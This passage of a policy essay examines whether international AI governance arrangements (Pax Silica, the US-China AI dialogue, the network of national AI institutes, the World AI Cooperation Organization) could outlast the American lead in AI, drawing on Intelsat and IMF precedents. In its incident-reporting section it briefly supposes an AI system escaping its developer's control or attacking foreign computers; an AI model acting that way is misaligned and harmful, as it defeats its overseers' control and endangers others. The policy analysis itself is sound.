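Distillation weakens the leader's position too. If Chinese companies already recover half of the American lead by training on American models, their government has less reason to accept limits in exchange for access. American companies are trying to prevent distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't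 follow American work at all. Better protection would therefore make an American offer of access more valuable, but it would also give followers more reason to resent needing it.

### Inducements that lose value and services that keep it

Access to a particular model is a poor foundation for a lasting regime. Epoch finds that open-weight models with similar general abilities have recently followed within four months on average, and members could then use one of those without obeying the regime's rules. The founder would have to keep supplying newer models, which it could do only while it led.

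Access to chips should hold its value longer than access to models. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was probably "many years behind" in chips (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). He had a political interest in saying so, but the gap in chips appears to be much wider than the gap in models. Belfield's plan would therefore have more time to become established than one based on access to models. Belfield acknowledges that his plan would be much less attractive if AI progress stopped depending on ever larger amounts of computing power.

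Withholding chips also encourages others to make their own. DeepSeek is adapting its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and Chinese buyers have ordered few of the Nvidia chips that Washington still lets them buy. Bessent attributes the weak orders to China's effort to build its own supply. The American conditions on satellite launches similarly strengthened the case for Ariane.

Incident reporting depends much less on who leads. If an AI system escapes its developer's control or attacks foreign computers, other governments want to know about it, regardless of whether the developer is ahead of their own companies or behind them. They may want to know more urgently when the two sides are level, because each has less time to work out whether an attack by the other was deliberate. Common tests become more useful as more governments accept the results. Both services fit Keohane's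 account of what a regime can do for its members without a hegemon.

Some kinds of monitoring would survive the loss of the lead better than others. Belfield proposes a registry of advanced chips and, later, features built into the chips that would help inspectors see how owners use them. This system could work well while nearly all advanced chips came from the United States and its allies, but it would miss a training run on Huawei chips unless China had agreed to the same features. Inspections of large data centres would work on anyone's hardware, but China would have to let the inspectors in. The founder might therefore have to win China's consent before losing control of the chip supply.

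The regime's survival also depends on whether the founder has weakened or withdrawn its support. If American companies fell behind but their government still wanted the regime, they could keep reporting incidents and submitting models for tests as ordinary members. If the United States pulled out while still leading, the other members could easily pay for a reporting office, but they couldn't make American companies report to it. The organisation might then survive but lack information about the systems that mattered most.

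### Gaps of months and reforms that take years

Governments can found an institution fairly quickly. Changing the distribution of power in an existing one usually takes much longer.

| Process | Months |
|---|---|
| Intelsat, from interim to permanent agreements in force (1964–73) | 102 |
| IMF quota reform, from agreement to entry into force (2010–16) | 61 |
| Trans-Pacific agreement, from American withdrawal to a revised treaty (2017–18) | 14 |
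| Pax Silica, from first meeting to a declaration on working groups (2025–26) | 11 |
| Average gap between American and Chinese AI models since 2023 | 7 |
| Average gap between closed and open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 |

Five years is a long time in AI. One index ranked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A regime that adjusted its votes as slowly as the IMF does could spend most of its existence with a distribution of votes that no longer matched its members' abilities. But if votes followed model rankings, they would change too often for anyone to plan around them.

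Computing power would be a steadier basis for votes, and members could recalculate their shares every year, as Intelsat did with satellite traffic. However, Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%. That is higher than the 61% of the votes the United States started with in Intelsat, so the other members would probably insist on a cap. Members would also have to agree on how to count chips that a company in one country rents in another.

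Slow enforcement could be more dangerous than slow changes to the votes. Suppose an American model becomes able to plan a serious cyberattack, and the regime makes its developer restrict access. If the gap on cyber tasks stays at six or seven months, anyone can download a model with similar abilities about half a year later. By then the regime needs either the cooperation of that model's developer or better defences against the attack. Rules that apply only to the leader and its allies can't contain this kind of danger for long.

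### What exists in late 2026

#### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. By June 2026 it had about twenty participants, including the European Union, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) describes it as having rested until then on declarations of principle. Ten participants signed another declaration in San Francisco on 15 November. In the text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they resolve to establish working groups. The Netherlands, which makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, did not sign.

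Some of what Pax Silica offers would survive the loss of the American lead. When the UAE joined, its minister of state said the country would get faster approval for investments in the United States and access to technology that many countries lack, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals* (2026). Faster approval would stay valuable as long as the American market did, but access to technology would become less attractive. A planned system for moving trusted cargo through Panama faster would be useful whoever built the best models.

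Withholding supplies from China would become harder, though. If Chinese companies took the lead, they would probably become the most valuable customers for Japanese materials and Dutch machines, and Pax Silica's members would lose more by refusing to sell to them. So far, the members have promised one another too little for those promises to stop them from selling.

#### The dialogue between the United States and China

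Chinese and American officials held their first talks on AI within their regular trade consultations in September 2026, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House then announced a separate dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By 11 November, Bessent had said that the two countries had launched it (Sputnik International, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes the dialogue as a way for each side to notify the other of threats from AI.

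Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. They also agreed that some minimal safeguards would be good, but Trump said they had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. In the same week, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

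The dialogue has so far produced very little that could last, and one bad quarrel over chips or Taiwan might end it, whoever was ahead in AI. But both sides would still want to be notified of threats if neither led in AI. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their direct communications link in 1963, when the Americans had far more nuclear weapons. They improved it in the early 1970s, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up, and it outlived the Soviet Union. Because the link cost little and restrained neither side, its survival is weak evidence that limits on AI development could also last.

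#### The network of national AI institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models, and in November 2024 they launched an international network of these institutes. Belfield named Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and the European Union among the participants, and hoped the network could grow into an international agency. The members, which do not include China, have run joint tests to compare their methods. In 2025 the United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name, and the network later did the same.

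The institutes' testing methods would survive the loss of the American lead best, since a good test for dangerous biological knowledge works on any country's model. They test American models before release because American companies let them. If Chinese companies took the lead, the institutes would lose early access to the leading models unless those companies made similar agreements. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so the institutes could test those without permission, but only after their public release.

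The institutes also have no power over each other or over foreign companies, which makes the network easy to maintain but limits what its survival would achieve. If the United States left, Britain and the other members could continue their work at a modest cost, much as the members of the interim appeal arrangement kept trade appeals going among themselves.

#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

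The AI organisation that China proposed in 2025 now exists. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) places the organisation outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years.

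China founded this regime while trailing the United States in AI, so the regime would lose nothing if the American lead disappeared. It would probably gain, because China could then offer members the best models as well as training. Xi presents it as an answer to the demands of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That appeal depends partly on many countries feeling left out of American arrangements. If China became dominant, it too would face the question of whether to accept limits on its power.

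Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the new organisation. Neither regime is yet binding on a country in that position, and membership in each lets it ask for better terms in the other. Kazakhstan's membership in both also suggests that states don't yet see the two as rival blocs they have to choose between.

### Whether the comparison with earlier regimes holds

The earlier cases all involve a lead that eventually shrinks, but an AI lead might grow instead. Abecassis and colleagues warn that gaps could widen dramatically as AI models speed up their own development. They also expect governments to stop companies from releasing open-weight models once these become dangerous enough, which would remove one way for followers to catch up. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that China's lag could grow to nine months because of tighter limits on chips and distillation.

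So far, there is little evidence of a runaway lead. The gap Epoch measures has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, and nine months would still be within that range. Each step in capability also takes many times more computing power than the one before, so a large advantage in chips gives a company a much smaller advantage in time. This might change if AI systems took over most AI research, and the past three years are a weak guide to what would happen then.

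If an AI lead were permanent, the question of whether a regime could survive its loss would not arise. The leader would also have little reason to found a regime that limited its own power, as in the earlier restraint example. A leader unsure whether its lead will grow or disappear might still want a regime as insurance, as long as the limits were modest.

A related problem, Qian suggests, is that Washington may never feel far enough ahead. When she asked people there how large a lead over China would let the United States slow down, none had a clear answer, and American policies suggested to her that larger was always better. A government that thinks this way will keep postponing any bargain that would shrink its lead, even if its measured lead is large enough to allow one. ChinaTalk replies that slowing down might shrink the lead less than people assume. If American companies held back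 new models for six months, Chinese companies would have fewer American models to learn from during that time, so the gap might hardly change.

States founded the earlier regimes, but companies hold the AI lead. A government can promise access to a model it neither owns nor fully controls only if the developer agrees. The Trump administration and Anthropic, for example, have been in open dispute since the company refused to remove protections from its technology. The lead also passes between American companies more easily than between countries, and the new leader may not honor what the previous one promised.

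Belfield answers that governments can control companies through their supplies. Training the most advanced models takes so many chips and so much electricity that only five to ten companies need close supervision, and a government could refuse chips to any that ignored its rules. This seems right for the countries where those companies are based, but it is less convincing for chips that foreign companies rent through intermediaries, a practice the United States was still trying to restrict in November 2026. Comsat's private ownership also did not end Intelsat, since the law directed the company to cooperate.

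Followers may also distrust any regime that the leader designed. China would have particular reason to distrust the coalition Amodei proposed in 2024, whose purpose is to get and stay ahead of it. Abecassis and colleagues argue that allies have more reason to fear losing access. Trump said at the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any form of global regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. His statement gives other countries little reason to think that the leading state would accept limits on itself.

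Supporters of leader-led regimes reply that shared control would reduce distrust. Belfield argues that a joint project of the United States and its allies would be more legitimate, and less open to misuse, than one run by a single state or company. This answer is reasonable for allies, which already depend on the United States for much else, but it does little to reassure China, which would be outside the project and have to rely on its members' promises about how they used it.

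The middle-power project avoids that difficulty with the United States but might recreate it for countries outside the project, which would depend on a club that wrote its own rules. The project could still be useful to its members without reaching the frontier. An ally that can fall back on a slightly weaker model of its own loses less if Washington cuts it off, so it can join an American regime with less fear and ask for better terms.
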